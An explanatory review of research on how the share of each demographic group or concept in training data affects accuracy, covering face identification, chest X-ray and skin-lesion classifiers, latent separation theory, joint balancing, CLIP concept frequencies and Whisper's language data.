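In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) trained models on sets of 70,000 photographs of 3,967 celebrities, varying the share of women among the celebrities from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The models' task was identification, which means looking for a person in a gallery of known people. They counted an answer as correct if the closest photograph in the gallery showed the same person. The test gallery had equal numbers of women and men. The table gives the results for one of their six models, a large ResNet-152 network trained with a method called CosFace.

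| Women's share of the people in the training set | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 95.1% | 87.2% |
| 20% | 95.1% | 88.6% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 89.7% |
| 80% | 91.8% | 89.6% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| 100% | 85.4% | 88.7% |

Women's share of the data clearly matters here. Increasing it from zero to 10% raised accuracy on women by five points with almost no loss of accuracy on men, much as the scaling formula predicts. Going from 10% to 50% added only 2.5 points, and beyond 50% accuracy on women fell slightly. With equal shares, women's error rate was still 1.5 to 1.6 times men's in all six models.

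The accuracy gap closed when women made up about 90% of the people in the training set, but mostly because the models became less accurate on men. Compared with training on equal shares, accuracy on men fell by two to six points, while accuracy on women changed by less than one point in every model. The worked example of the scaling formula shows the same pattern.

### When an unequal racial mix gives more equal results

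Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues ran a similar experiment with race in their 2021 paper, *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*. Their training data came from a collection that sorts people into four categories: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Their main experiment compared 89 training mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They measured how accurately the models identified whether two photographs showed the same person, using 6,000 pairs from each category, and defined bias as the variance in accuracy across the four categories.

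Some mixes were more accurate than the equal mix, and some were less biased. A mix with 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other three categories had the same average accuracy as the equal mix, 75%, but less variance. The highest average accuracy and the lowest variance both came from mixes with no Indian faces. The most accurate mix was 75% African and 25% Caucasian, and the one with the lowest variance was 25% African and 75% Asian.

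Some results also contradict the intervention version. The networks recognised Asian faces better after training only on African or only on Caucasian faces than after training only on Asian ones. This may be partly because Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training data than in the test data. Gwilliam and colleagues doubt that this mismatch is enough to defend balancing, because an even split between African and Caucasian faces should then have been the least biased mix, and it was not.

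The result is still a poor guide to the ideal mix. Among 89 mixes, some will beat an equal split by luck. Low variance can also come from lower accuracy for the best-served group, just as the gap between women and men closed because accuracy fell for men. The broader pattern is more convincing, because various mixes that included African faces had low variance.

### More people or more photographs of each person

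A developer can raise a group's share by adding new people or by adding photographs of people already in the dataset. Gwilliam and colleagues compared the two, starting with 2,500 people from each category and ten photographs per person, then adding 12,500 photographs to one category. They added either five photographs of each existing person or ten photographs each of 1,250 new people. Adding photographs of existing people raised accuracy more in all but one combination of added category and tested category. Extra photographs of existing Caucasian people raised accuracy almost equally for African and Caucasian faces.

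Cherepanova and colleagues also found that the number of photographs per person can matter a lot. When women made up 20% of the people in the training set but had as many photographs each as men, the ResNet-152 model in the table above had an accuracy of 88.6% on women. Its accuracy on women was 75.3% when half of the people were women but only 20% of the photographs were of women.

Much of that difference came from the training method. A common procedure tries to correct for imbalance by repeating the photographs of people who have few, so that every person gets equal weight. This made the effect of imbalance worse. When the team trained models without the procedure, a shortage of photographs usually had about the same effect as a shortage of people.

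### The people in the gallery

In identification, unlike ordinary classification, the result for one face depends on who else is in the gallery of faces being searched, because each of those people is a possible wrong match. Software rarely confuses a woman with a man, so adding women to the gallery mainly raises the chance of a wrong match for women.

Cherepanova and colleagues measured this with models trained on equal numbers of women and men. For a ResNet-152 network trained with the ArcFace method, accuracy on women fell from 95.0% to 92.0% as women's share of the people in the gallery rose from 10% to 90%. This is the opposite of what the test-set version of the hypothesis predicts. Adding more photographs of each woman raised accuracy, because each photograph was another chance for a correct match. Accuracy on women rose from 79.8% to 91.2% as their share of the gallery's photographs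 rose from 20% to 80%.

These effects can hide a gap when a developer splits one unbalanced collection into training and test sets. When women were 10% of the people in the training set, the same type of network had an error rate of 18.6% on women and 6.9% on men in a balanced gallery. When women were also 10% of the people in the gallery, the rates were 9.4% and 6.4%. Having few women in the gallery made the test easier for women and hid most of the harm from having few women in the training data.

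### Hair and beards in the test photographs

Cherepanova and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights. These networks still recognised men better than women in a balanced gallery. This agrees with what Klare and colleagues found for their two simple algorithms, and suggests that part of the gap comes from the test photographs.

*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) traced much of that difference to hair. In its mugshot data, about 90% of the photographs of African American men and 70% of those of white men showed facial hair. Two men look less alike if only one has a beard or only one is bald, so these differences make false matches between men rarer. Women's hair tends to cover more of the face and to vary more, which can make two photographs of the same woman look less alike.

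To compare women and men fairly, the team removed photographs that showed baldness or facial hair. They then paired each woman's photograph with a man's in which hair covered nearly the same part of the picture. They tested both ArcFace and a matcher trained on equal numbers of women and men, with equal numbers of photographs of each. The table gives the distance between women's and men's scores for pairs of different people, which is zero when the average scores are the same. These scores determine the false match rate.

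| Test photographs | ArcFace: before matching hair | After | Balanced matcher: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshots, African American | 0.509 | 0.129 | 0.410 | 0.085 |
| Mugshots, white | 0.246 | 0.185 | 0.287 | 0.113 |
| University portraits, white | 0.224 | 0.061 | 0.204 | 0.023 |

Matching hair narrowed the gap far more than balancing the training set did. The matcher trained on balanced data was less accurate overall than ArcFace, and its gaps before hair was matched were about as large. For same-person pairs, matching hair cut the distance between women's and men's scores by 65% to 100%.

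To test whether chance could explain these results, Bhatta and colleagues drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size from the original photographs. For African American faces and ArcFace, the average distance between different-person scores was 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so chance cannot explain a fall to 0.129. For white mugshots, the average was 0.235 with a standard deviation of 0.030, so 0.185 is much less unusual. The same-person results are the weakest, because few same-person pairs remained and the random subsets varied widely.

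The matching also kept only 2,127 of 56,245 photographs of African American men. In a check, the software used to detect facial hair correctly labelled only 32 of 100 clean-shaven African American men, so the men who passed the filter may not be typical. All the photographs came from controlled settings, and hair may matter less in pictures from the web.

Even if hair explains most of the gap, women still face more false matches in practice, because real users do not have matching hairstyles. Bhatta and colleagues suggest asking people to pull their hair back for official photographs, or designing software that accounts for hairstyle. More varied hairstyles in the training data might also help. The balanced matcher was not a test of this, because its developers equalised only the numbers of people and photographs.

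### One threshold for everybody

Most systems use one threshold for all users. In *Face Recognition* (2020), Robinson, Livitz and colleagues tested this approach on 20,000 photographs of 800 people, divided equally among women and men from four ethnic groups. Their network had been trained on a collection that was about 85% white. False match rates differed between subgroups by up to a factor of two.

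The team then chose a separate threshold for each subgroup, which required no retraining or new data. This brought every subgroup close to the intended false match rate and also let the software accept slightly more same-person pairs. At a false match rate of 1%, the average acceptance rate rose from 52.6% to 53.1%.

As with the anomaly detectors for chest X-rays, separate thresholds work best when groups differ mainly in the overall level of their scores. This seems true of the posed photographs that Albiero and colleagues used. Once they set women's and men's thresholds to give the same false match rate, accuracy was nearly equal. In the web photographs of Asian faces, accuracy remained much lower for women even with their own threshold, because pairs of photographs of the same woman often had low scores. Raising women's threshold there would prevent false matches but also wrongly reject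 more women.

Robinson and colleagues chose the threshold based on the ethnic group of the person in the first photograph, which they assumed was known. They report similar results when software estimated the group. Such estimates can be wrong, and some people do not fit any of the categories.

The choice of test pairs affects the threshold too. Robinson and colleagues found that the vast majority of errors involved people from the same subgroup. Many random test pairs combine a woman with a man or people from different ethnic groups, and the software can easily tell these apart, so the false match rate looks lower than it is for people who resemble each other. Phillips, O'Toole and colleagues (2012) found in *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance* that measured accuracy differed substantially with the racial mix of the non-matching pairs.

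### Do the gaps persist in current systems?

Face recognition has improved greatly since these experiments. Slides by Grother, who led NIST's 2019 study, show broad and lasting reductions in false non-matches in the algorithms that one American company, Rank One Computing, submitted between 2017 and 2026. He lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

But demographic differences have not disappeared. NIST tracks them in *FRTE Demographics* and notes that the effects it finds in one-to-one comparisons would also matter if the same algorithm searched a database. To measure false non-matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that one in 100,000 pairs of different people match overall.

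With a threshold of this kind, better software does not necessarily make false match rates more equal. Suppose two groups supply equal numbers of pairs, and one has a false match rate ten times the other's. A new algorithm could halve the false non-matches in both groups while leaving the overall false match rate at one in 100,000 and the tenfold difference unchanged. Developers have to measure false matches separately for each group to know whether they have become more equal.

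Large differences are not inevitable. In NIST's 2019 summary, which Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces, some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable demographic differences in false matches. The summary does not identify the cause, which could be the mix of training data, the way the algorithms search a database, or something else.

False matches had led to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one case, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A more accurate match might have prevented the arrest, but police would also have prevented it by comparing Woodruff with the footage.

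## What decides whether a group's share matters?

Adding women to an all-male training set made face identification more accurate for women, but in one collection of chest X-rays, women's share of the training data hardly affected accuracy for them. In *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (first posted in December 2025 and since retitled), Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share matters when the model's internal representation of that group differs from its representation of everyone else. A developer can estimate this difference before collecting more data, and could use it to predict which of the two results to expect.

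### Sensitivity across many kinds of group

In each experiment, the team first trains a network on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tunes it on one of eleven mixes of the same size, in which a group's share ranges from 0% to 100%. In the main experiments, fine-tuning changes only the network's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a yes or no. Other experiments retrain the whole network. The team tests each mix nine times, using three pre-trained networks and three random splits of the data.

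The four tasks are telling odd from even handwritten digits, finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the MIMIC collection, identifying malignant skin lesions, and flagging toxic online comments. Each attribute divides the data into two groups. Some attributes, such as sex and race, describe people, and others, such as the type of X-ray machine, describe the image. Comments are grouped by what they mention rather than who wrote them, so the two groups for "race" are comments that mention race and comments that don't. The team also split each dataset at random as a control.

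The table shows the change in accuracy on a group as its share rises from 0% to 100%, estimated from the fitted straight line and averaged over the two groups. Changes are in percentage points of balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative ones.

| Dataset | Groups | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Front or side view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
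| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed machine | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays | White or not white | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Chest X-rays | Random | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | On the trunk or a limb | 1.0 | 8.2 |
| Skin lesions | Women or men | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Skin lesions | Random | −0.1 | −1.0 |
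| Comments | Mention sexual orientation or not | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Comments | Mention race or not | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Comments | Before or after 2017 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Comments | Random | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Allocation sensitivity ranges from zero to about 13 points. The random splits, where share cannot matter, produced changes of up to one point, so effects of that size in the skin and comment data may be noise. An attribute's name is a poor guide to whether a group's share matters. For example, women's share made no clear difference for chest X-rays but made a difference of almost six points for skin lesions.

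The amount of retraining matters too. When the team retrained only the last layer, no attribute changed accuracy by more than two points. When they trained networks from scratch on each mix, the loss (the penalty that training minimises) changed about ten times as steeply as in the last-layer experiments. Share will therefore tend to matter less in studies that retrain only the end of a network.

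### Three predictors that do not work reliably

Developers usually expect extra data to help a group most when the group was scarce in pre-training, when the model initially performs poorly on it, or when one of its labels is much rarer than the other. Alloula and colleagues checked whether each of these properties correlated with the slope of a group's loss against its share of the data.

No factor predicted how much a group's share mattered in all three real datasets. Scarcity in pre-training had no significant correlation with it in any of them, and some groups with under 20% of the pre-training data gained nothing from a larger share in fine-tuning. For skin lesions, all three correlations were close to zero.

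The other two predictors worked very well in the comment data, though, with correlations of 0.93 for starting accuracy and −0.95 for class imbalance. Groups with worse starting accuracy gained more from a larger share, as the usual view predicts. The chest X-rays showed the same pattern more weakly, with a correlation of 0.52. Even so, the results as a whole rule out a general rule based on starting accuracy.

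### Latent separation

The latent separation hypothesis is that the distance between two groups in a pre-trained model's latent representations determines how much their shares matter in fine-tuning. A latent representation is the list of numbers a neural network computes from an input, which its last layer uses to make a decision. The last layer can learn about women from men's X-rays if both groups' images produce similar lists. Otherwise, a rule that works for men may fail for women, and the last layer must be trained on examples of both.

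The comparison has to hold the label constant. If fluid around the lungs is more common in men, a model that represents fluid well will represent men and women differently overall, even if it represents sick men exactly like sick women. Alloula and colleagues therefore compare sick women with sick men and healthy women with healthy men, then average the two distances.

Their main measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions P and Q divided into bins b, it is

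TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ_b |P(b) − Q(b)|.

Suppose the representations of healthy women fall into three bins in the proportions 50%, 30% and 20%, and those of healthy men in 40%, 30% and 30%. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between these proportions, or (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

### A limit on how much share can matter

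The theorem in the paper concerns two classifiers that use the same representation but have different last layers, such as one fine-tuned mostly on women and one fine-tuned mostly on men. If the two groups' representations differ by at most ε for each label, then for either group a,

|change in accuracy on a| ≤ 2ε + |change in overall accuracy|.

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy on a fixed test set. (One statement of the theorem in the paper has 4ε, but the full proof gives the tighter 2ε.)

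The proof uses the fact that a last layer divides the space of possible representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. The layer's accuracy on sick women is the probability that a sick woman's representation falls in the "yes" region. Since sick women and sick men differ by at most ε, sick women differ by at most ε from all sick patients pooled. The same is true of healthy patients, so each classifier's accuracy on women is within ε of its overall accuracy. The two classifiers' accuracies on women therefore differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracies.

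Suppose ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 0.005 between two mixes. Accuracy on women can then change by at most 2 × 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.065. A classifier that is 85% accurate on women with one mix must be between 78.5% and 91.5% accurate with the other. That range is much wider than most of the effects in the table, so even a small distance allows a change that a hospital would care about.

The proof does not depend on how the two classifiers were trained, so the limit applies equally to a change in share, a change in the labels or a different learning algorithm. The same reasoning limits the gap between the groups to ε for any single classifier. If balanced accuracy differs by ten points between women and men, their representations must differ by at least 0.1 for at least one label. A developer can therefore take reassurance from the theorem only when the gap between the groups is not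 large.

The distance also sets only an upper limit on the effect, so the effect can be small even when the distance is large. For example, a representation could have just two numbers, one recording the patient's sex and the other the amount of fluid around the lungs. Women and men never overlap on the first number, so the distance between them is 1. A last layer that uses only the second number will still work equally well for both, and it could learn to do so from men alone.

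### Coloured digits

In the digit experiment, which illustrates the hypothesis, Alloula and colleagues coloured the digits red or green and trained a small network to tell odd from even. They then compared grouping the images by colour with grouping them by whether the digit was below or above five. Colour is irrelevant to the task, but the network has to recognise something about the digit's shape. The distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the distance between red and green digits. The red-green distance was close to the distance between random groups.

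Accuracy on low or high digits dropped sharply when the fine-tuning data included few of them, but accuracy on red or green digits barely changed, even when one colour was missing. The three usual predictors could not have indicated this difference in advance, because both pairs of groups had equal numbers of odd and even digits, equal starting accuracy and equal shares of the pre-training data.

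However, this example favors the hypothesis, because its two groups differ more completely than most pairs of patient groups do. Low and high digits are different numerals, so removing the high digits removes every 6 and 8 from which the last layer could learn what an even number looks like.

### Evidence from real data

In all three real datasets, the further apart groups were in the pre-trained model, the more the classifier's performance on them depended on their share of the data. The correlation was significant with total variation distance and held with two other distance measures. It also held when the team retrained the whole network or trained from scratch. In the chest X-rays, groups defined by attributes of the image, such as the view, were further apart than groups defined by sex or race, and their shares mattered more.

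The main correlations use the slope of the loss, which depends on the model's confidence as well as its decisions. In the last-layer experiments, the loss sometimes changed while accuracy did not. For example, the loss for comments that mention sexual orientation fell clearly as their share rose, but accuracy stayed the same, so someone using the classifier only for yes-or-no decisions would have noticed no improvement.

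Part of the pattern may also come from differences between groups in how common each label is. Of the comments that mention sexual orientation, 26% are toxic, compared with 11% of the rest, and the figures for race are almost the same. Raising the share of these comments also raises the share of toxic ones. These two attributes had both the largest effects in the comment data and the largest differences in toxicity, so the two explanations are hard to separate in this experiment.

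The chest X-rays are better evidence. Fluid is about 10 percentage points more common in front views than in side views, and about 12 points more common in patients over 60 than in younger ones. Yet when the whole network was retrained, changing the mix of views had almost four times the effect of changing the mix of ages. Latent separation can explain that gap, but disease rates cannot, because they differ about as much between views as between age groups.

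Alloula and colleagues describe the separation between trunk and limb lesions in the skin data as comparable to that between random groups, so a group's share should hardly matter. Accuracy changed by one point when only the last layer was retrained, but by 8.2 points when the whole network was retrained. Fine-tuning may have changed how the network represents the two kinds of lesion, although the team found that separations generally stayed about the same.

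The correlations also rest on few points, with only five attributes in the skin data and six in the comments. The X-ray data has eleven, but they overlap. Hospitals mostly use portable machines for patients too ill to stand, who are also more likely to be lying down and to have tubes or wires in the picture. Several of the most separated groups may therefore reflect one difference, between very sick patients and the rest.

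### How reliable are the distances?

The distance is hard to estimate because a representation contains hundreds of numbers. The team compresses it to fewer numbers, divides each number's range into 50 bins, calculates the total variation distance for each one separately and averages the results.

This average can be far below the distance in the theorem. Suppose each of two numbers is high half the time in both groups, but the two always match for women and always differ for men. The average distance is then 0, even though the two numbers together identify a person's group perfectly. A limit calculated from the averaged distances is therefore only an estimate, and the true limit may be higher.

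Small samples cause the opposite error, making the distance look larger because the examples fall unevenly across the bins by chance. The skin test set has 1,000 images, of which 175 are malignant, and even its random groups had a distance above 0.25. The calculated limit on the change in accuracy was over 0.5 for every skin attribute, which is practically useless.

Comments that mention sexual orientation make up 3% of the comment data. If the test set of 12,243 comments has the same proportions, about 95 toxic comments mention sexual orientation, or two per bin. Some of that group's apparent separation may therefore reflect its small size. The two alternative distance measures reduce this concern because they do not use bins, but small samples can affect them too.

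### Forcing the groups together

Separation and sensitivity could be correlated because something else causes both, so Alloula and colleagues tried reducing the separation directly. While pre-training a network on chest X-rays, they added a penalty for the distance between the two groups' average representations within each label. They did this for the five attributes with high separation, including age, view and type of machine.

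The average distance fell from 0.995 to 0.87. The change in accuracy across fine-tuning mixes fell from one point to zero, as the hypothesis predicts.

Overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, which makes the result hard to interpret. The penalty may have destroyed information the model needed to detect fluid. A model that has lost nearly six points of accuracy might respond less to any change in its training data, whatever the distance between the groups. The theorem does not resolve this, because at a distance of 0.87 it allows a change of any size. The experiment is some evidence that separation causes sensitivity, but a better test would reduce the separation without lowering the model's accuracy.

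### Two radiology models

The most practical test used two large radiology models built by other teams, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on over a million images. Alloula and colleagues ran 16,000 MIMIC training images through each model and trained a single layer on the resulting representations. Hospitals and companies often adapt large models this way because it takes little computing power.

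The team first measured the distances between groups. In both models, groups defined by the imaging were the furthest apart, followed by those defined by age, sex and ethnicity. The hypothesis therefore implied that a developer should balance the type of machine and the view before balancing sex or ethnicity.

The results agreed. Training on equal numbers of front and side views, rather than one view alone, raised average accuracy across the two groups by just over two points with CheXagent and just over three with RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing by sex or race had little effect. Across all attributes, the correlation between distance and sensitivity ranged from 0.60 to 0.95, depending on the model and the distance measure. When the team also adjusted some of CheXagent's inner layers, the correlation was 0.78 and the gain from balancing by view was about three points.

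These gains come from comparing an equal split with a training set that leaves one group out, and few developers start from such an extreme. In the earlier experiments, the loss changed about twice as steeply when a group's share was below 10% or above 90% as it did over the whole range. If a fifth of a hospital's images are already taken from the side, raising that share to half would probably improve performance by less than two or three points.

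The distances also don't show which mix is best, and Alloula and colleagues decline to recommend one. A developer who already has a labelled sample that records each patient's group could use the distances to choose which attribute to spend money on.

All these experiments redistribute examples from one collection. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, instead added intensive care patients from other hospitals. They found no significant relation between the change in an ethnic group's share and the change in accuracy on that group. How closely the added patients resembled the original ones did not predict the change in accuracy either.

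### Information in the image and in the model

The chest X-ray results may seem to conflict with an earlier idea, subgroup separability. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, define it as how easily a classifier can identify a person's group from an image. They trained classifiers to do this for eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. The AUC ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in MIMIC chest X-rays, where women's share of the data hardly mattered.

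The two measures differ in what the network was trained to find. Jones and Glocker trained a network to find any sign of sex in the image, while Alloula and colleagues examined a network trained to find fluid, which need not retain that information. Consistent with this, sex and age were more separated in the two large radiology models, which have to represent many features of an X-ray, than in the network trained only for fluid.

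Separability does help predict the effects of wrong labels, as the strength of proxies did in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments. Jones and Glocker marked a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy, then trained disease classifiers on this data. Where the AUC for identifying the group was below 0.9, accuracy on correctly labelled test data did not fall significantly for either group. Where the AUC was higher, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. For sex in MIMIC, accuracy also fell for the group with correct labels. Jones and Glocker suggest that the classifier had stopped learning about one sex from the other, which left it with less useful data on each. If so, wrong labels can make a group's share matter where it previously did not.

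In the mathematical model in *Bias-inducing geometries* (2022), accuracy on each group depends on both the two groups' shares of the data and how similar their correct classification rules are. Latent separation doesn't measure this similarity directly, because two groups can be far apart and follow the same rule, or be close together in most respects and need different rules.

The choice of groups also limits the findings. The share of white patients hardly mattered in MIMIC, but ethnicity may still matter, because "not white" combines people who may differ from each other as much as from white patients. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues found that with some choices of groups, trying to reduce bias gave worse results than doing nothing. Sometimes the best way to improve fairness between one set of groups was to rebalance or adjust the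 training using a different set.

### When the group predicts the label

A classifier can also do badly on a group because the group is correlated with a label in the training data. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) examines when balancing the data can fix this. In its main example, a set of celebrity photographs, about half of the women but 7% of the men have blond hair, so a classifier for blond hair can learn to use signs of sex as a shortcut. Training on equal numbers of women and men would not remove that shortcut.

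Schrouff and colleagues study joint balancing, which removes the link by giving each combination of group and label the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

Suppose a dataset has photographs of 1,000 women, 500 of them blond, and 1,000 men, 70 of them blond. Blond men make up 3.5% of the photographs. If sex and hair colour were unrelated, they would make up 0.5 × 0.285, or 14.25%, so each blond man gets a weight of 14.25 / 3.5, or about 4.1. Each blond woman gets a weight of 0.57. After weighting, 28.5% of each sex is blond, so sex no longer predicts hair colour.

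Whether this produces a good classifier depends on which variables cause which. The team built four tasks in which they controlled the causes, and tested the classifiers on data with no link between the attribute and the label. In three tasks, the classifier labels a handwritten digit as small or large, with coloured noise added to the image. In the fourth, it predicts from a product review's text whether readers found the review helpful, with artificial endings added to common words.

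| Task | Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour linked to size | Not balanced | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, colour linked to size | Jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, word endings linked to rating | Equal numbers of each rating | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, word endings linked to rating | Jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits, with a second misleading mark | Jointly balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% |
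| Digits, colour depends on size and the attribute | Jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked well in the first digit task. The digit determines its own shape, and the colour is added separately, so once colour no longer predicts the digit's size, using it doesn't help the classifier. In the third task, a green cross in one corner of the image was also linked to the digit's size, and balancing the colours left that link in place. In the last task, the colour depended partly on the digit, so using it could still improve the classifier's overall performance while making it worse for one group.

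The reviews have a less obvious problem because the text causes the rating, whereas a digit causes its image. Suppose readers rate a review as helpful either because it is well written or because of some other advantage that tends to go with one word ending. Reviews with that ending can then earn a good rating with worse writing. Writing quality and word endings are unrelated in the original data. Joint balancing gives both endings the same proportion of good ratings, which removes the link between ending and rating but makes the reviews with the advantaged ending worse written on average.

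Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing works under two conditions. First, among examples with the same label, the features that genuinely indicate the label must have the same distribution in every group. Second, within each group, the remaining features must be unrelated to the label and to those genuine features. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and joint balancing can still fail in practice if a poor representation mixes the two kinds of feature.

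Low latent separation requires the whole representation to be similar across groups, whereas Schrouff and colleagues' first condition requires this only of the features that indicate the label. A classifier that encodes colour can therefore meet the first condition without having low latent separation, and joint balancing can then teach it to ignore the colour.

In real tasks, nobody knows the full set of causes. On balanced test data from the celebrity photographs, joint balancing raised accuracy on the worst group from 31.4% to 67.4%, while average accuracy reached 83.9%. Pre-training the network on a large image collection raised the worst group's accuracy to 72.6% but left a clear gap. When Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on the original data with a penalty for relying on the person's sex, accuracy on the worst group fell to 14.6%. They think this pattern suggests that some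 other attribute also misleads the classifier, but they could not identify it.

Pan and colleagues also treat each combination of label and attribute as a group. They tested their method for calculating how to adjust the mix of groups on photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Repeating photographs until all four combinations were equally common gave an average accuracy of 76.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%. Aiming for the calculated mix instead raised these to 82.1% and 54.1%. But the team had chosen a starting mix for which their theory predicted a large advantage over balancing. For many other starting mixes, their method changes the mix in roughly the same direction as balancing.

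## Does the rule hold for large models trained on web data?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew which group each example belonged to and could set each group's share. Developers of large models pretrain them on billions of images, sentences or recordings from the web, and almost none of these come with group labels, so finding a group's share means estimating it with software. What a model learns from one group also often carries over to others. A model trained mostly on English text learns things that help it with German, so German's share describes only part of the data that matters for German.

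Much of the evidence concerns kinds of object and languages, which software can count, rather than groups of people.

### Counting concepts in millions of captions

CLIP is a widely used type of model with two neural networks, one for images and one for text, trained to turn a photograph and its caption into similar lists of numbers. To classify a new photograph, a developer writes a caption for each possible label, such as "A photo of a goldfish", and the model picks the caption whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model was not trained on labelled examples for the task.

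The model's training data may still have included plenty of goldfish. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) estimated how often 4,029 concepts appear in five web collections. They searched the captions for each concept's words, ran an image-tagging model over the pictures, and counted a pair only if the concept turned up in both picture and caption. The two often didn't match, and in one collection of 15 million pairs from Flickr, 36% had no concept in common between picture and caption.

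The team then compared these counts with the accuracy of CLIP models trained on four of the collections, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs. Across 17 classification tests, average accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, n:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(n).

Suppose a is 10 and b is 10, in percentage points. The model is then 30% accurate on a concept with 100 pictures, 40% with 1,000, 50% with 10,000 and 60% with 100,000. Going from 30% to 40% takes 900 more pictures, while going from 50% to 60% takes 90,000. Doubling a concept's pictures adds only about three points, however many it had to begin with. More common concepts do better on average, as the ranking version predicts, but accuracy is far from proportional to share.

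Share and number also rise together within a single collection, so the pattern can't show which of them matters.

### Common things may also be easier to recognise

This relation is a correlation, since Udandarao and colleagues did not add pictures of a concept and retrain the model. They did check two other explanations. Common concepts might do better because the web collection contains near-copies of the test pictures, so the team looked at a model trained on a set of 200 million picture-caption pairs after the 50 million most similar to the tests had been removed. Its accuracy was much lower, but the straight line remained. The line also appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pictures and captions, whose mix of concepts differed from the web's.

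Neither check rules out that rare concepts are harder to recognize. The team collected 130,000 test pictures of the 290 rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. But telling one small snake from another is difficult with any amount of data. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for better models.

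*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) seems to contradict the straight line. It reports only a weak correlation between a class's frequency and CLIP's accuracy on it, and good accuracy on some rare classes. Both results can be right, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged many concepts of similar frequency before drawing their lines. If accuracy on individual concepts ranges from 10% to 90% at every frequency while the average climbs from 40% to 60%, the averages form a straight line even though frequency and accuracy barely correlate across individual concepts. Frequency then predicts average accuracy over a thousand concepts much better than it predicts accuracy on a single subgroup, which is what an auditor usually wants to know.

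This evidence is also indirect, because concepts differ from subgroups. "Goldfish" is one of the answers the model can give, so a model with no goldfish in its training data has never learned what a goldfish looks like. A subgroup such as women in a set of chest X-rays includes both healthy and sick patients, and the model can also learn about the disease from men.

A concept's frequency isn't the only count that matters. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) examines pairs of concepts, using pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two concepts appear together than chance would produce:

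PMI(x, y) = log [P(x and y) / (P(x) × P(y))].

CLIP's accuracy on artificial images that combined concepts had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, which was also associated with an accuracy gap of 18%. This evidence is also correlational, but it suggests that a model can fail on a familiar object when it appears in an unfamiliar combination. No single concept's share of the data would reveal this.

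A larger dataset can improve performance on rare concepts even if their share of the data stays the same. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* that performance on many common Western-centred tests levelled off at 100 billion examples, while performance on tests of cultural diversity and rare languages still improved. They also warn that filters meant to improve data quality can reduce cultural diversity, so a developer who uses one may change groups' shares without knowing it.

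### Hours of speech and errors in transcription

Training data is easier to count by language than by concept, and the best-known fit between a group's data and its errors comes from speech recognition. OpenAI trained its Whisper model on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, most of it English. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) compares the hours of training data in each language with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The test uses the same sentences in every language, so no language has an easier text.

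On logarithmic scales, the amount of data accounted for 83% of the variation in error between languages. The error rate halved for every 16-fold increase in hours of data. If a language with 100 hours has an error rate of 40%, this trend predicts 20% for a language with 1,600 hours and 10% for one with 25,600. This trend corresponds to an exponent of 0.25 and no floor in the per-group scaling formula.

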